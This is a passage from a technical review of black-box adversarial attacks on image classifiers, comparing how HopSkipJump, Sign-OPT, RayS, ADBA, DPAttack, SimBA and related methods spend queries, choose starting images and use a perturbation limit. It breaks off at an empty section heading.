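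Once a decision-based attack has finished, the evaluator can compare the final image's distance from the original with any threshold. Zheng and colleagues' main comparison uses 0.03 in this way, to determine which final images count as successes. The search itself may spend most of its time far outside the ball of that radius.

Their general pseudocode for decision-based attacks is confusing because it lists a "maximum perturbation" ε among the settings. It also ends the loop as soon as an updated image is misclassified. Taken literally, this would stop the attack at the first candidate it accepted, with the distance barely reduced. The pseudocode is probably a loose adaptation of the score-based version, and it isn't a reliable guide to what ε does.

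Zheng and colleagues could have included decision-based attacks in their test of ε, since Chen and colleagues plot the success rate of three such attacks against the distance threshold at a given query budget. In their test of query budgets, Zheng and colleagues held the success rate of the decision-based attacks at 100% and reported the mean squared difference between the adversarial and clean images. That 100% is not evidence of the attacks' strength, because they start from an image that is already misclassified.

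The attack still needs a norm, even without a radius. An attack can succeed at minimising ℓ2 distance and do badly at an ℓ∞ threshold.

### Finding a starting image

An untargeted attack can start from an image with any wrong label, and the classifier usually assigns one to random noise. Brendel and colleagues draw every pixel value at random from the full range and redraw if the image gets the original label. The resulting image is far from the clean one. On the 224 × 224 input, with values from 0 to 1, the typical ℓ2 distance is 112 if the clean image is a uniform mid-grey, and more for any other image.

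Chen and colleagues start closer to the clean image by blending it with uniform noise and gradually increasing the weight of the noise until the label changes. If a weight of 20% is enough, the starting image is a fifth as far from the clean image as pure noise would be. Each weight they try uses a query, but the shorter distance may save many more later.

A model is unlikely to give noise one particular label out of 1,000, so a targeted attack normally starts from a real image of the target class. Chen and colleagues pick one at random from the test set, and Xu and colleagues take one from the training set. (One passage in Chen and colleagues' paper assigns the noise to targeted attacks and the target-class image to untargeted ones, but their description of the experiments is correct.) The attacker has to confirm with a query that the model gives the image the target label, because a photograph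 of a bus can't be the starting point for the label "bus" if the model classifies it as a tram.

The choice of starting image may matter more for targeted attacks than for untargeted ones. Brendel and colleagues found that the results of their untargeted attack were very stable across different starting images. Chen and colleagues suspect that starting from an arbitrary image of the target class can trap a targeted attack in a bad local minimum, an adversarial image that no small step improves although another is much closer to the original image. These views are compatible because an untargeted attack can finish in any wrong class, while a targeted attack must stay in the target class and so has fewer ways to escape a local minimum. But Chen and colleagues offer the trap as a possible explanation for the slower progress of targeted attacks, and they did not test it separately.

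*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) argues that most attacks are still designed mainly around the later search and largely neglect the start, and it proposes using prior information to choose the initial direction. It uses "starting point" to mean the image near the boundary found by a first search along this direction. In other papers the term can mean the original misclassified image, which may be many times farther away, so readers comparing starting distances need to check which meaning each paper uses.

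Attacks being compared should all start from the same image. Otherwise, an attack that happens to start at a distance of 40 may look better than one that starts at 90, even if its search is worse. Chen and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both start all attacks from the same image in their targeted experiments.

An evaluator also has to decide what to do when the attack finds no starting image. In their analysis of which images are hard to attack, Zheng and colleagues recorded query numbers for decision-based attacks only on images where initialisation had succeeded, so it evidently failed on some. The 100% success rate at the start applies only to images where initialisation succeeds. If an evaluator leaves the failures out of the total, an attack with unreliable initialisation will look stronger than it is.

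## How the search toward the clean image spends its queries

The first few queries of a decision-based attack often bring the largest gain. The attacker draws a straight line from the starting image to the clean one and queries the midpoint. If the midpoint is adversarial, the label must change between it and the clean image; otherwise, the label must change between the midpoint and the starting image. Either way, the attacker keeps that half of the line and queries its midpoint next. If the starting image is a photograph of a bus at a distance of 90 from the clean image, ten queries locate a boundary crossing to within 90/2¹⁰, or about 0.09.

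This binary search gets no closer to the clean image than the boundary crossing it finds. To get closer, the attack has to move sideways to a nearer part of the boundary, and it uses most of its queries to find out which way to move. Boundary Attack tries random moves one at a time. HopSkipJump combines the labels of many random probes into one direction. Ray-search attacks search over directions from the clean image and measure the distance to the boundary along them.

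### Boundary Attack

Let D be the distance between the current adversarial image and the clean one. Brendel and colleagues repeat these steps:

1. Draw a random vector and scale it to a small share a of the distance, so that its length is aD.
2. Add it to the current image, then project the result onto the sphere of radius D around the clean image. The image has now moved sideways without getting nearer or farther.
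3. Move it towards the clean image by a small share b of the distance.
4. Query the result. Keep it if it is still adversarial, and otherwise go back to the previous image.

With D = 60, a = 0.1 and b = 0.01, the image moves 6 units sideways and then inward until it is 59.4 units from the clean image.

The attack adjusts a and b as it runs. To do this, it also queries the image after the sideways step, before moving inward, so a try uses one query if the sideways step fails and two if it succeeds. If the boundary is nearly flat over the length of the step, about half of the sideways steps should stay adversarial. If far fewer do, the attack reduces a. If about half or more do, it increases a, since longer steps make faster progress. It adjusts b in a similar way, and has converged when b shrinks to zero.

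Boundary Attack gains nothing from a failed step because it discards the result. Chen and colleagues see this as one source of the attack's inefficiency. The discarded result is informative because, if a small step in one direction crosses the boundary, a step in the opposite direction would probably have stayed on the adversarial side.

The flat-boundary model shows how quickly the gains shrink. Let r be the distance from the clean image to the nearest point of a flat boundary, and d the number of image values. After a sideways step of length aD, the attack can shorten the distance by a share of roughly

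a √(D²/r² − 1) × z/√d − a²/2,

where z is a random number from a standard normal distribution. If the result is negative, the step has failed. The first term is the random movement across the boundary, and the second is the cost of following the sphere's curve. Suppose the attack always knew the best value of a and could then move inward exactly as far as the boundary. The average gain per try would be about

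0.2 × (D²/r² − 1)/d.

On the 150,528-value input, an attack at ten times the necessary distance from the clean image would need about 76 tries to get 1% closer. At 1.4 times the necessary distance, the same 1% would take about 7,800 tries. Getting from a distant start to within 10% of the necessary distance would take about 660,000 tries.

A real run has to find its step lengths by trial and error, so it should be slower. Brendel and colleagues found that Boundary Attack used an average of 1.2 million queries per image on a ResNet-50, over 20 images. DeepFool, a white-box attack, needed about 7 predictions and 37 gradient computations. These counts are for complete runs, but Boundary Attack reached almost imperceptible perturbations much earlier.

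### HopSkipJump

HopSkipJump, the attack by Chen and colleagues, learns from the failed moves too. For ℓ2, round t goes as follows:

1. Run a binary search between the current adversarial image and the clean one. Stop at an image xₜ that is just on the adversarial side of the boundary.
2. Draw B random vectors u₁, …, u_B of length 1 and query the probes xₜ + δu_b, where δ is a very small length. Write φ_b = +1 if a probe is adversarial and −1 if it is not.
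3. Combine the replies into an estimated direction, where φ̄ is the average of all the φ_b:

   v = (1/(B − 1)) × Σ_b (φ_b − φ̄) u_b

4. Step from xₜ in the direction of v, starting with a step length of D/√t. Halve the length until the new image is adversarial.

The next round begins with a binary search from this new image.

The vector v estimates the gradient of the margin S. At the boundary, this gradient points straight into the adversarial region, so step 4 usually moves the image away from the clean one. This helps because it puts the image deeper inside the adversarial region, and the next binary search can approach the boundary along a different line.

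For example, take an image with two values and a boundary whose true direction is (0.8, 0.6). The probes (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) are adversarial, while (−0.8, 0.6) and (0, −1) are not. The average reply φ̄ is 0, so the attack adds the first two vectors and subtracts the other two, which gives (2.4, 1.2). Dividing by B − 1 = 3 gives v = (0.8, 0.4), about 10 degrees off the true direction. The length of v doesn't matter because the attack rescales it to 1.

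Subtracting φ̄ gives the rarer reply more weight. If 80 of 100 probes are adversarial, φ̄ is 0.6, so each adversarial probe gets a weight of 0.4 and each of the others gets −1.6. Chen and colleagues prove that when the replies are lopsided enough, the subtraction reduces the estimate's random error without changing its expected direction.

In a real image the estimate is much less accurate. Xu and colleagues derive a formula for estimates built from the signs of q perpendicular probes. The cosine of the angle between such an estimate and the true gradient has an average square of

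(2(q − 1)/π + 1)/d.

Random vectors in 150,528 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the formula also roughly applies to HopSkipJump. A single probe gives a typical cosine of 0.0026, and 100 probes give 0.021, still almost 89 degrees off. Even 150,528 probes, one per image value, would give only 0.80.

A cosine of 0.021 can still be very useful if the image is far away. Suppose the boundary is flat and D = 100r. In round 1 the step has length D, so it takes the image about 2.1r into the adversarial region. Its distance from the clean image, measured at right angles to the boundary, grows from r to 3.1r. The step also lengthens the total distance by a factor of about √2, but the binary search then divides it by 3.1, leaving about 46% of the original distance.

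If D is only 10r, the same step adds 0.21r, and the round ends about 17% farther from the clean image than it began. Later rounds use shorter steps and more probes. In round 25, with 500 probes and a step of D/5, an image at 10r would move about 7% closer. Because a round can increase the distance and the algorithm published by Chen and colleagues returns the image from the last round, an evaluator should record the smallest adversarial distance so far.

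### Where 1,000 queries go

For ℓ2, Chen and colleagues stop the binary search when the remaining interval is at most d^(−3/2) of the line's length. On the ImageNet input, d^(3/2) is about 58 million, which is between 2²⁵ and 2²⁶, so each search takes 26 queries. (Their ℓ∞ setting, d^(−2), takes 35.)

The search has to be this precise because the probes are short. The attack sets their length δ to D/d. At D = 60, the probes are about 0.0004 long, and after 26 halvings the image is within 0.000001 of the boundary. Under the flat model, at least 19% of the probes then cross the boundary, which is enough for a useful estimate. If the search stopped six queries earlier, the image could be 64 times as far from the boundary, and all 100 probes would probably be adversarial. Every φ_b − φ̄ would then be zero, so the 100 queries would not give the attack a direction.

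Longer probes would work with a less precise search, but they would also be more sensitive to the boundary's curvature. Chen and colleagues' bound on the error in the average direction grows with (δd)². A probe as short as 0.0004 changes a typical image value by about 0.000001, so a service that rounds its input to 256 levels would erase most of it.

Precision is also less useful if the labels near the boundary are unreliable. One defence that Chen and colleagues tested classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote. HopSkipJump was unstable against this defence until they loosened the search threshold to 0.01, which takes only 7 queries to reach.

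The number of probes starts at 100 and grows as 100√t, so that the estimates become more accurate over time. With 26 queries per search, the spending on ImageNet is:

| Round t | Binary search | Probes | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 100 | 126 |
| 2 | 26 | 141 | 293 |
| 3 | 26 | 173 | 492 |
| 4 | 26 | 200 | 718 |
| 5 | 26 | 224 | 968 |
| 6 | 26 | 245 | 1,239 |

About five rounds fit into 1,000 queries. The table leaves out the step-length checks, at least one per round, and a last binary search before the attack returns its image. Adding five checks and that search brings the total to 999, not counting the queries used to find the starting image.

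The number of rounds grows more slowly than the query budget. By the same count, 5,000 queries allow 16 rounds, 10,000 allow 26, and 25,000, the limit in Chen and colleagues' main comparison, allow 49. The binary search takes 21% of the queries in round 1 but under 4% in round 49, so almost all of a large budget goes into estimating directions.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Chen and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the ℓ2 attack converges. This version attacks a two-class classifier and uses the true gradient of S, which a decision-based attacker can't see. The proof also assumes that S is smooth and that the size of its gradient stays above some positive constant everywhere on the boundary.

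Let cₜ be the cosine of the angle between the gradient at xₜ and the line from the clean image to xₜ. If the step length in round t is D × t^(−q), for some q strictly between ½ and 1, then

0 ≤ 1 − cₜ ≤ C t^(q−1)

for some constant C. The right-hand side shrinks to zero, so cₜ approaches 1 and the line meets the boundary at a right angle. Such an image is a stationary point, where a very small move along the boundary makes no first-order difference to the distance.

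The nearest adversarial image is normally a stationary point, but it need not be the only one. Suppose a clean image lies between two flat, parallel walls, 1 unit from the left wall and 3 units from the right, and everything beyond either wall is adversarial. A search that starts beyond the right wall will end at the point on that wall directly opposite the clean image, at a distance of 3, because every small move along the wall increases the distance and the binary search always returns to the same wall. This satisfies the theorem's definition of convergence, although an adversarial image exists at a third of the distance.

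There is some evidence that this happens in practice, though it did little harm in the one published example. Brendel and colleagues ran Boundary Attack ten times on the same image, and the runs ended in two clearly different perturbations of similar size.

The theorem also doesn't quite cover the attack that people run. The standard step length, D/√t, corresponds to q = ½, which is just outside the permitted range. A separate theorem shows that the estimated direction is correct on average as the probe length approaches zero, but it doesn't establish how many rounds the attack needs. *Sign-OPT* likewise criticizes HopSkipJump for analyzing the estimate's errors without giving a convergence rate. On ImageNet, Chen and colleagues found that the attack had not converged after 25,000 queries. At ordinary budgets, the attack is more likely to run out of queries than to settle at the wrong stationary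 point.

### OPT and Sign-OPT

Ray search describes each adversarial image by a direction θ from the clean image x and a distance along it. In OPT, the first attack of this kind, Cheng and colleagues define

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which x + λθ/‖θ‖ is adversarial,

and then look for the direction with the smallest g. Unlike the label, this distance usually changes only slightly when the direction does, so the attacker can use methods designed for continuous functions. The classifier itself need not be smooth, and Cheng and colleagues also attacked models made of decision trees, which have no gradient.

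However, measuring one value of g takes many queries. Suppose the boundary is 10 units away in the current direction, and the attacker wants to measure a slightly different direction in which it is 10.23 away. OPT first queries the new direction at 10 and finds that the image is not adversarial. It then increases the distance by 1% at a time, to 10.1, 10.201 and 10.303, where the label changes. A binary search between the last two values takes 10 more queries to reach a precision of 0.0001, for a total of 14.

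To estimate the gradient of g, OPT measures 20 random directions close to the current one and averages

(g(θ + βu) − g(θ))/β × u

over the 20 random vectors u, with β = 0.005. At 14 queries each, this costs 280 queries. The attack then spends more on testing different step lengths.

*Sign-OPT* reduces the number of queries needed to test a direction to one. It adds a small random vector to the current direction θ and queries the image at the old distance g(θ). The label shows whether the boundary is closer or farther in the new direction. The attack multiplies each random vector by −1 if the boundary is closer and +1 if it is farther, adds up 200 of the results, and moves θ in the direction opposite to the sum. It measures the new distance with a full search only after choosing the step.

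By Xu and colleagues' formula, the 20 exact measurements in OPT give an estimate whose cosine with the gradient is typically √(20/d), or 0.012 on the ImageNet input. The 200 signs in Sign-OPT give 0.029. Sign-OPT's estimate is therefore about two and a half times as well aligned with the gradient, and it takes 200 queries instead of 280. Measuring the exact size of each difference gives the attacker some information, but much less than spending the same queries on new directions. In the Sign-OPT paper's experiments, the attack needed 5 to 10 times fewer queries than the earlier attacks.

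Sign-OPT's single query is almost the same as a HopSkipJump probe, since both test whether an image very close to a known boundary point is adversarial. Unlike HopSkipJump, Sign-OPT keeps the distance from the clean image constant, but this rules out only one of 150,528 dimensions. It is therefore unsurprising that the two attacks performed similarly when *Sign-OPT* compared them on small images. HopSkipJump was slightly faster at first, and Sign-OPT sometimes ended slightly closer to the clean image.

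Both ray-search attacks have convergence theorems, but these too concern stationary points. For Sign-OPT, the bound on the expected gradient after T rounds with Q signs each is of the order of

√d/√T + d/√Q.

More rounds reduce only the first term. With Q = 200 signs per round on the ImageNet input, the second term is about 10,600 before multiplying by an unknown constant. Making it small would take more than d² signs per round, so the theorem guarantees very little for an attack that uses 200. The experiments are better evidence, and they suggest that Q affects how fast the attack converges but not where it ends up.

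A ray may also cross the boundary several times. The function g is defined by the first crossing, but a binary search over a long interval may find a later one. *Sign-OPT* notes that binary search is reliable only over a short interval, and that a longer one needs a fine-grained scan first. If the attacker skips the scan, the resulting image is still adversarial but may be farther from the clean image than necessary.

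### RayS

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) uses no gradients. It is an attack for the ℓ∞ norm and considers only directions in which every image value moves by the same amount, up or down. Such a direction is a list of d signs, +1 or −1, and its radius is the amount every value must move before the label changes.

The attack starts with all signs at +1, which makes the whole image brighter. It then flips the signs in one block at a time, starting with the entire image, then each half, each quarter and so on. After each flip, it uses one query to test the new direction at the smallest radius found so far. If the image isn't adversarial there, the attack drops the new direction. Otherwise it runs a binary search for the new, smaller radius.

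Suppose the best radius so far is 0.20. Flipping the first half of the signs gives an image that is not adversarial at 0.20, so the attack moves on. Flipping the second half gives an image that is adversarial at 0.20, so the attack runs a binary search between 0 and 0.20, which takes 8 more queries to reach a precision of 0.001 and finds a radius of 0.14. The failed flip uses 1 query and the successful one uses 9, because the attack measures the radius precisely only when it already knows that the radius will improve.

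If every flip failed, the stages from 1 block to 256 blocks would take 511 queries. A budget of 1,000 queries would run out in the next stage, which has 512 blocks of 294 values each. Successful flips take more queries, so a real run gets less far. Chen and Gu prove that, with enough queries, flipping single values will lead to a direction that no single flip can improve. But one pass over all the values of an ImageNet image takes at least 150,528 queries, so practical runs stop long before the guarantee applies.

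Large blocks work because neighbouring values in an image often need to move the same way. When they don't, gains in one part of a block cancel losses in another. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* identifies this as a weakness of RayS, which cuts the image into equal blocks regardless of its content. The same paper describes how a later attack, ADBA, saves queries on radius measurements. ADBA flips two neighbouring blocks separately and tests both resulting directions at the current radius. If only one is adversarial, ADBA keeps it without measuring its exact radius. If both are, ADBA lowers the radius until one fails, which takes at most about eight steps.

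The paper also compares the search with guessing signs at random. For a CIFAR-10 image, its bound implies that about 15 trillion random sign patterns are enough for an even chance of finding one with a cosine of 0.1 to the true gradient. The bound is very pessimistic, since a normal approximation gives about 45 million, but both numbers are far beyond any usual query budget. An attack doesn't need every sign, though. Earlier experiments cited in the paper achieved success rates above 70% with the correct signs for only the top 20–30% of the gradient's values.

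RayS is harder to use for targeted attacks. In OPT, the direction from the tiger cat to a bus photograph always works because it leads to an image that the model labels "bus". RayS would keep only the sign of each difference between the two images, so the ray misses the photograph and may never enter the "bus" region. Yuan and colleagues tested 200 radii along each of many such directions. On an ImageNet model, only 10.1% of the directions derived from images of the target class reached that class, compared with 0.5% of those derived from images of other classes. Their own attack, GuidedRay, therefore generates varied candidates from target-class images and screens each with one query before starting a RayS-style search.

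### ARS-OPT and momentum

The ray-search attacks that follow an estimated gradient normally use each estimate for one step and then discard it. In ARS-OPT, from December 2025, Xu and colleagues add momentum, a running record of earlier estimates. The attack keeps two vectors, the current direction θ and the momentum m, which are equal at the start. In each round it does the following:

1. Mix the two into a lookahead direction, (1 − α)θ + αm, where α is between 0 and 1.
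2. At the lookahead direction, combine the signs from q single queries into one vector v, as in Sign-OPT. Then measure how quickly the boundary distance changes along v, which requires full distance searches.
3. Set the new θ by stepping from the lookahead direction against this measured slope.
4. Update m with the same slope, multiplied by d/(2(q − 1)/π + 1).

The multiplication corrects for how little of the gradient the attack measures. With 200 probes on a 150,528-value input, the measured slope along v captures on average only 1/1,179 of the true gradient. Multiplying by 1,179 makes the estimate correct on average, although any single estimate is still mostly noise. Momentum can help because the noise partly cancels over several rounds while the useful part adds up.

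Xu and colleagues prove that in an idealised version, the gap to the best possible distance shrinks in proportion to 1/T² after T rounds. For Sign-OPT, their analysis gives a slower rate of (ln T)/T. Both results assume that the distance function is smooth. The faster rate also requires it to be convex, or bowl-shaped, so that the search can't get stuck in a separate local minimum. The two walls in the earlier example already violate convexity. The rate also takes many rounds to matter, because each round contributes to the bound in proportion to the same 1/1,179, and a budget of 10,000 queries covers fewer than 50 rounds of 200 probes.

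The experiments are therefore more informative than the theorem. Xu and colleagues compared their attacks with 13 earlier ones on 1,000 ImageNet images. The table gives mean ℓ2 distances, where lower is better. The "coarse grid" column shows the variant with the 56 × 56 grid.

| Model and task | Queries | Sign-OPT | ARS-OPT | ARS-OPT, coarse grid | Best of the 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4, untargeted | 10,000 | 8.79 | 9.30 | 3.92 | 3.12 |
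| Swin Transformer, untargeted | 10,000 | 9.90 | 7.21 | 3.99 | 4.90 |
| Inception-v4, targeted | 20,000 | 16.28 | 12.69 | 7.38 | 8.12 |
| Swin Transformer, targeted | 20,000 | 19.95 | 6.96 | 3.79 | 8.91 |

The paper's best variants surpass all 13 attacks, as it claims, but plain ARS-OPT does worse than several of those attacks in three of the four rows. On Inception-v4, it even does slightly worse than Sign-OPT in the untargeted attack. In both untargeted rows, the best earlier attack uses two surrogate models, and a variant of ARS-OPT that also uses two does better, at 3.05 and 3.23.

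Momentum seems most useful in targeted attacks, where ARS-OPT beats Sign-OPT on both models. Xu and colleagues say this is because looking ahead makes the attack less likely to get stuck in a local minimum. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate momentum, because ARS-OPT also uses a preset step length, while Sign-OPT searches for a good one. The coarse grid has a clearer effect, since it reduces the distance by 42–58% in every row while the rest of the method stays the same.

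## Decision-based attacks that do work to a fixed limit

Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and the ray-search attacks try to get as close to the clean image as they can. Some decision-based attacks instead stop at the first adversarial image within a preset ε, and some score-based attacks have no preset ball. These exceptions help show how much of the difference between decision-based and score-based attacks comes from the feedback and how much from the choice of formulation.

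### Label-only NES

Ilyas and colleagues arrived at their label-only attack through an easier case, in which a targeted attacker sees the top class and its probability. Even this attacker can't usefully start from the clean image. If the model returns "tiger cat, 0.60" and the target is "bus", the reply contains no bus probability for the attacker to raise. The attack therefore starts from a photograph of a bus and searches inside a large ℓ∞ ball around the clean image, which it gradually shrinks:

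1. Set the radius to 0.5 and clip the bus photograph to that ball.
2. Use NES to estimate, from 50 queries, how to raise the target probability.
3. Take a step in that direction, clip the result to the ball and query it. If the target label is gone, try shorter steps.
4. If a step keeps the label, shrink the radius by 0.001. If none does, back off to a larger radius and shrink it by half as much from then on.
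5. Stop when the radius has reached ε and the model still returns the target label.

They used this version against Google Cloud Vision. Starting from a photograph of a dog, they produced an image that was within 0.1 of a photograph of skiers in ℓ∞ and had "dog" as its top label.

An attacker who sees only labels needs a substitute for the probability. Ilyas and colleagues use robustness to noise. They make 50 copies of an image, add a random change of up to 0.001 to each pixel value, and count how many copies the model still labels "bus". If 40 do, the image gets a score of 0.80, which NES uses in place of the probability.

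The substitute is informative only very close to the decision boundary. Under the flat-boundary model, if an image is an ℓ2 distance of 0.005 inside the adversarial region, there is about a 98% chance that every query for a gradient estimate returns "bus", in which case the estimate is zero. But the attack can still shrink the ball, which moves the image closer to the boundary until some of the labels change.

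"Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information" (2018) reports a median of 49,624 queries at ε = 0.05 when the attacker sees the top probability and 2.7 million when it sees only labels. Each gradient estimate takes 50 queries in the first case and 50 × 50 = 2,500 in the second, where each score is estimated from the labels of 50 noisy copies. The medians therefore correspond to about 990 and 1,080 gradient estimates, so almost all of the 54-fold increase comes from using 50 labels to estimate each score.

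This uses labels inefficiently, because the attack averages over the noise and doesn't record which random changes kept the label. Even if the averages were exact, 25 pairs of NES probes would give an estimate with a typical cosine similarity of only 0.010 to the true gradient. The formula of Xu and colleagues gives a cosine similarity of about 0.077 for 2,500 labels from separate directions, used as in HopSkipJump.

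### ADBA

In *ADBA*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) also state the task with a fixed limit. An image has the value 0 if the model misclassifies it and −1 otherwise, and the attacker must maximise this value over all images within ℓ∞ distance ε of the original. Because this value doesn't show which changes bring an image closer to misclassification, they replace the task with the one from RayS, which is to find the list of signs that gives the direction with the shortest distance to the decision boundary.

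The search starts with every sign at +1 and a radius of 1, which gives a plain white image once the values are clipped to the valid range. The algorithm assumes, without a query, that the model mislabels this image. The search ends when the radius falls to ε or the query budget runs out.

ADBA compares two candidate directions without finding the exact distance to the boundary in either. Suppose the current radius is 0.20, and the boundary is 0.14 away in one new direction and 0.09 away in the other. Both are adversarial at 0.20, so the attack tries 0.10. Only the second direction is adversarial there, so the attack keeps it and sets the radius to 0.10. This takes four queries. Searching both directions to a precision of 0.001 would take about eight more queries per direction after the first two. The attack loses a little accuracy, because the true distance is 0.09.

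Halving the radius is not the best choice of test. If a share a of directions have their boundary below the test radius, and the two candidates are independent, the chance that exactly one is adversarial is

2a(1 − a).

This probability is highest, at one half, when a is one half. A comparison then takes two tests, or four queries, on average. The variant ADBA-md therefore tests at the median of a curve fitted to measured boundary distances. With the paper's settings, the median is about 73% of the current radius. ADBA-md used 3.4 to 3.9 queries per comparison, compared with 4.3 to 4.8 for halving. These averages include pairs that the attack rejected after two queries, so they don't directly confirm the predicted four.

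Wang and colleagues ran untargeted attacks with ε = 0.05 and a cap of 10,000 queries on 1,000 images for each of six ImageNet models. These are the results for ResNet-50:

| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 9.2% | 2,097 | 1,387 |
| Sign-OPT | 22.5% | 3,042 | 1,727 |
| HopSkipJump | 12.7% | 1,220 | 401 |
| RayS | 98.8% | 1,244 | 721 |
| ADBA | 97.9% | 769 | 339 |
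| ADBA-md | 99.3% | 686 | 273 |

The query counts evidently leave out failures, since HopSkipJump's mean would otherwise be about 8,900. The comparison between RayS and ADBA is fair in this respect because both succeed on nearly every image. Across the six models, ADBA-md needed between 42% and 65% of RayS's mean queries. (One of the paper's entries looks like a copying error, because RayS on DenseNet has exactly the same mean and median as HopSkipJump on Inception v3.)

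Anyone implementing ADBA from the paper should follow the text instead of the pseudocode. The pseudocode lowers the upper end of the search interval to the new test radius before testing it, so if both directions fail there, the search cannot go back up to a radius that works. Even the correct version can return a radius it has not tested when the two directions are too close to separate, so an evaluator should confirm the final image with one more query.

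### DPAttack

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* analyses why flipping signs works and builds an attack called DPAttack on the result. The analysis compares RayS with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a white-box attack that moves every image value by ε in the direction that increases the classifier's loss. If s is the list of signs of the true gradient and v the list that RayS ends with, the main theorem states that

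s · v ≥ (‖∇L‖₁ / G) × (1 − ϖ).

The left side is the number of correct signs minus the number of wrong ones. On the right, ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, G is an upper limit on each absolute value, and ϖ adds up the errors RayS makes in choosing which blocks to flip. If the average absolute value is a tenth of G and RayS makes no errors, the theorem guarantees that at least 55% of the signs are correct. If ϖ reaches 1, the theorem guarantees nothing, and it doesn't limit ϖ. It shows what the search approximates, but it can't be used to predict how well an attack will do on a given network.

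DPAttack changes both the starting direction and the blocks. To choose a starting direction, it generates random noise that is strongest in the frequency bands where the clean image varies most, then keeps only the signs, which takes no queries. On ResNet-50, the boundary was on average 0.078 away in ℓ∞ along such a direction, compared with 0.363 for Gaussian noise. The attack then flips groups of neighbouring values that have the same sign in the starting direction, whereas RayS and ADBA cut the image into equal blocks.

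The paper's ablation suggests that the two changes, to the start and to the blocks, depend on each other. With 500 queries against a vision transformer, ADBA's search succeeded on 75.5% of images from the all-plus start and 77.0% from DPAttack's start. Changing the blocks as well raised this to 85.5%. On a network trained to resist attacks, ADBA's search succeeded on 45.0% of images from the all-plus start but only 37.0% from DPAttack's start, while the full attack reached 50.5%.

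The main comparison uses 200 images, ε = 0.05 and caps from 5 to 5,000 queries. These are the success rates for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50:

| Query cap | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

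DPAttack's lead over ADBA is 32.5 percentage points at 50 queries and disappears by 5,000. HopSkipJump's success rate falls from 20.0% at a cap of 300 queries to 16.5% at 400, which can't happen within a single run. The results at different caps must therefore come from separate runs with some random variation, so small differences in the table mean little.

The version in the table spends about 15 queries choosing a block size for its frequency analysis. Another version uses the block size that did best on average across the caps, and it succeeded on 37% of images within 10 queries. That block size was chosen with hindsight, but the result shows that a good first guess can succeed with almost no feedback.

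### What the preset ε does

Label-only NES, ADBA and DPAttack all have a preset ε, but the pseudocode of their main loops uses it only in the stopping condition. If an evaluator runs ADBA twice on the same image, with ε = 0.10 and then ε = 0.05, both runs submit the same queries until the radius reaches 0.10. The first run then stops, and the second continues. The same holds for the other two attacks if both runs use the same random seed.

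These attacks therefore work to a fixed limit without searching inside a fixed ball. Label-only NES comes closest to searching inside one because it clips every new step to a ball, but that ball starts at a radius of 0.5 regardless of the final ε. The direction that the sign-flipping attacks look for doesn't depend on ε either, because the gradient's signs are the same at every radius.

An attacker who sees only labels could also stay inside a small fixed ball from the beginning and try random patterns until one succeeds. Suya and colleagues found that Square Attack's first random pattern, which uses no feedback, fooled Inception v3 on about 35% of images, apparently at their default ε of 16/255. But on the remaining images, the attacker would learn almost nothing from each failure.

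### Score-based attacks without a preset ball

SimBA, introduced by Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, is a score-based attack that starts from the clean image and moves steadily away from it. In the simplest version, each step changes one colour value of one pixel:

1. Pick a value at random that the attack has not tried before.
2. Add 0.2 to it and query the image. Keep the change if the probability of the true class falls.
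3. Otherwise, subtract 0.2 instead and query again. Keep that change if the probability falls, and leave the value alone if it doesn't.
4. Stop when the label changes.

The attack never projects the image into a ball. Each step is at right angles to all the earlier ones, so after T accepted steps the ℓ2 distance is

0.2 × √T.

After 225 steps the distance is 3, and at the limit of 10,000 steps it would be 20. Guo and colleagues include a maximum distance in their problem statement, but their algorithm has no setting for it. The step length and the number of steps limit the distance instead. Halving the step length allows four times as many steps for the same distance.

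The median untargeted run on ImageNet took 944 queries. At the reported 1.4 to 1.5 queries per step, that is about 650 steps and an ℓ2 distance of about 5. Many of these successes would count as failures at the threshold of 3 that Zheng and colleagues use in *BlackboxBench*. For targeted attacks, Guo and colleagues report 100% success with a median of 7,038 queries. Like the success rate of a decision-based attack, that 100% is hard to interpret without a limit on distance. A variant that changes low-frequency patterns instead of pixels needed only 4,854 queries, but failed on about 2.5% of images even after 60,000.

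SimBA stops at its first adversarial image, so it doesn't minimise distance either. ZOO, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), does. It adapts a white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner, which in outline minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c × (a penalty while the model still gives the wrong answer for the attacker),

where c sets how much misclassification counts relative to distance. ZOO replaces the gradient with estimates from scores, using two queries for each image value, and updates a small batch of values at a time. Since distance is part of the objective, the search needs no radius. Ilyas and colleagues gave this as a reason for not comparing NES with ZOO directly. The two attacks use different norms, and ZOO optimises for a fixed budget instead of stopping at a limit.

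| Attack | Feedback | Starting image | Role of a preset ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | all scores | clean image | confines every query |
| SimBA | all scores | clean image | none |
| ZOO | all scores | clean image | none |
| NES, top class only | top score | image of the target class | ends the search |
| Label-only NES | label | image of the target class | ends the search |
| ADBA | label | white image | ends the search |
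| Boundary Attack | label | any adversarial image | none |

In this table, the starting image depends on the feedback, while the use of ε varies among attacks with the same feedback. An attack can start from the clean image if the replies near that image can guide the attacker. Suya and colleagues point out that an untargeted attacker who sees only the top score can still start from the clean image, because the top score there belongs to the true class and the attacker can try to lower it. A targeted attacker with the same access has to start elsewhere.

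The lack of a fixed perturbation ball therefore has two causes. Label-only feedback makes it impractical to search inside a small ball from the start, and the researcher chooses whether the attack stops at a preset distance or keeps getting closer to the original input.

### Which search methods suit which formulation

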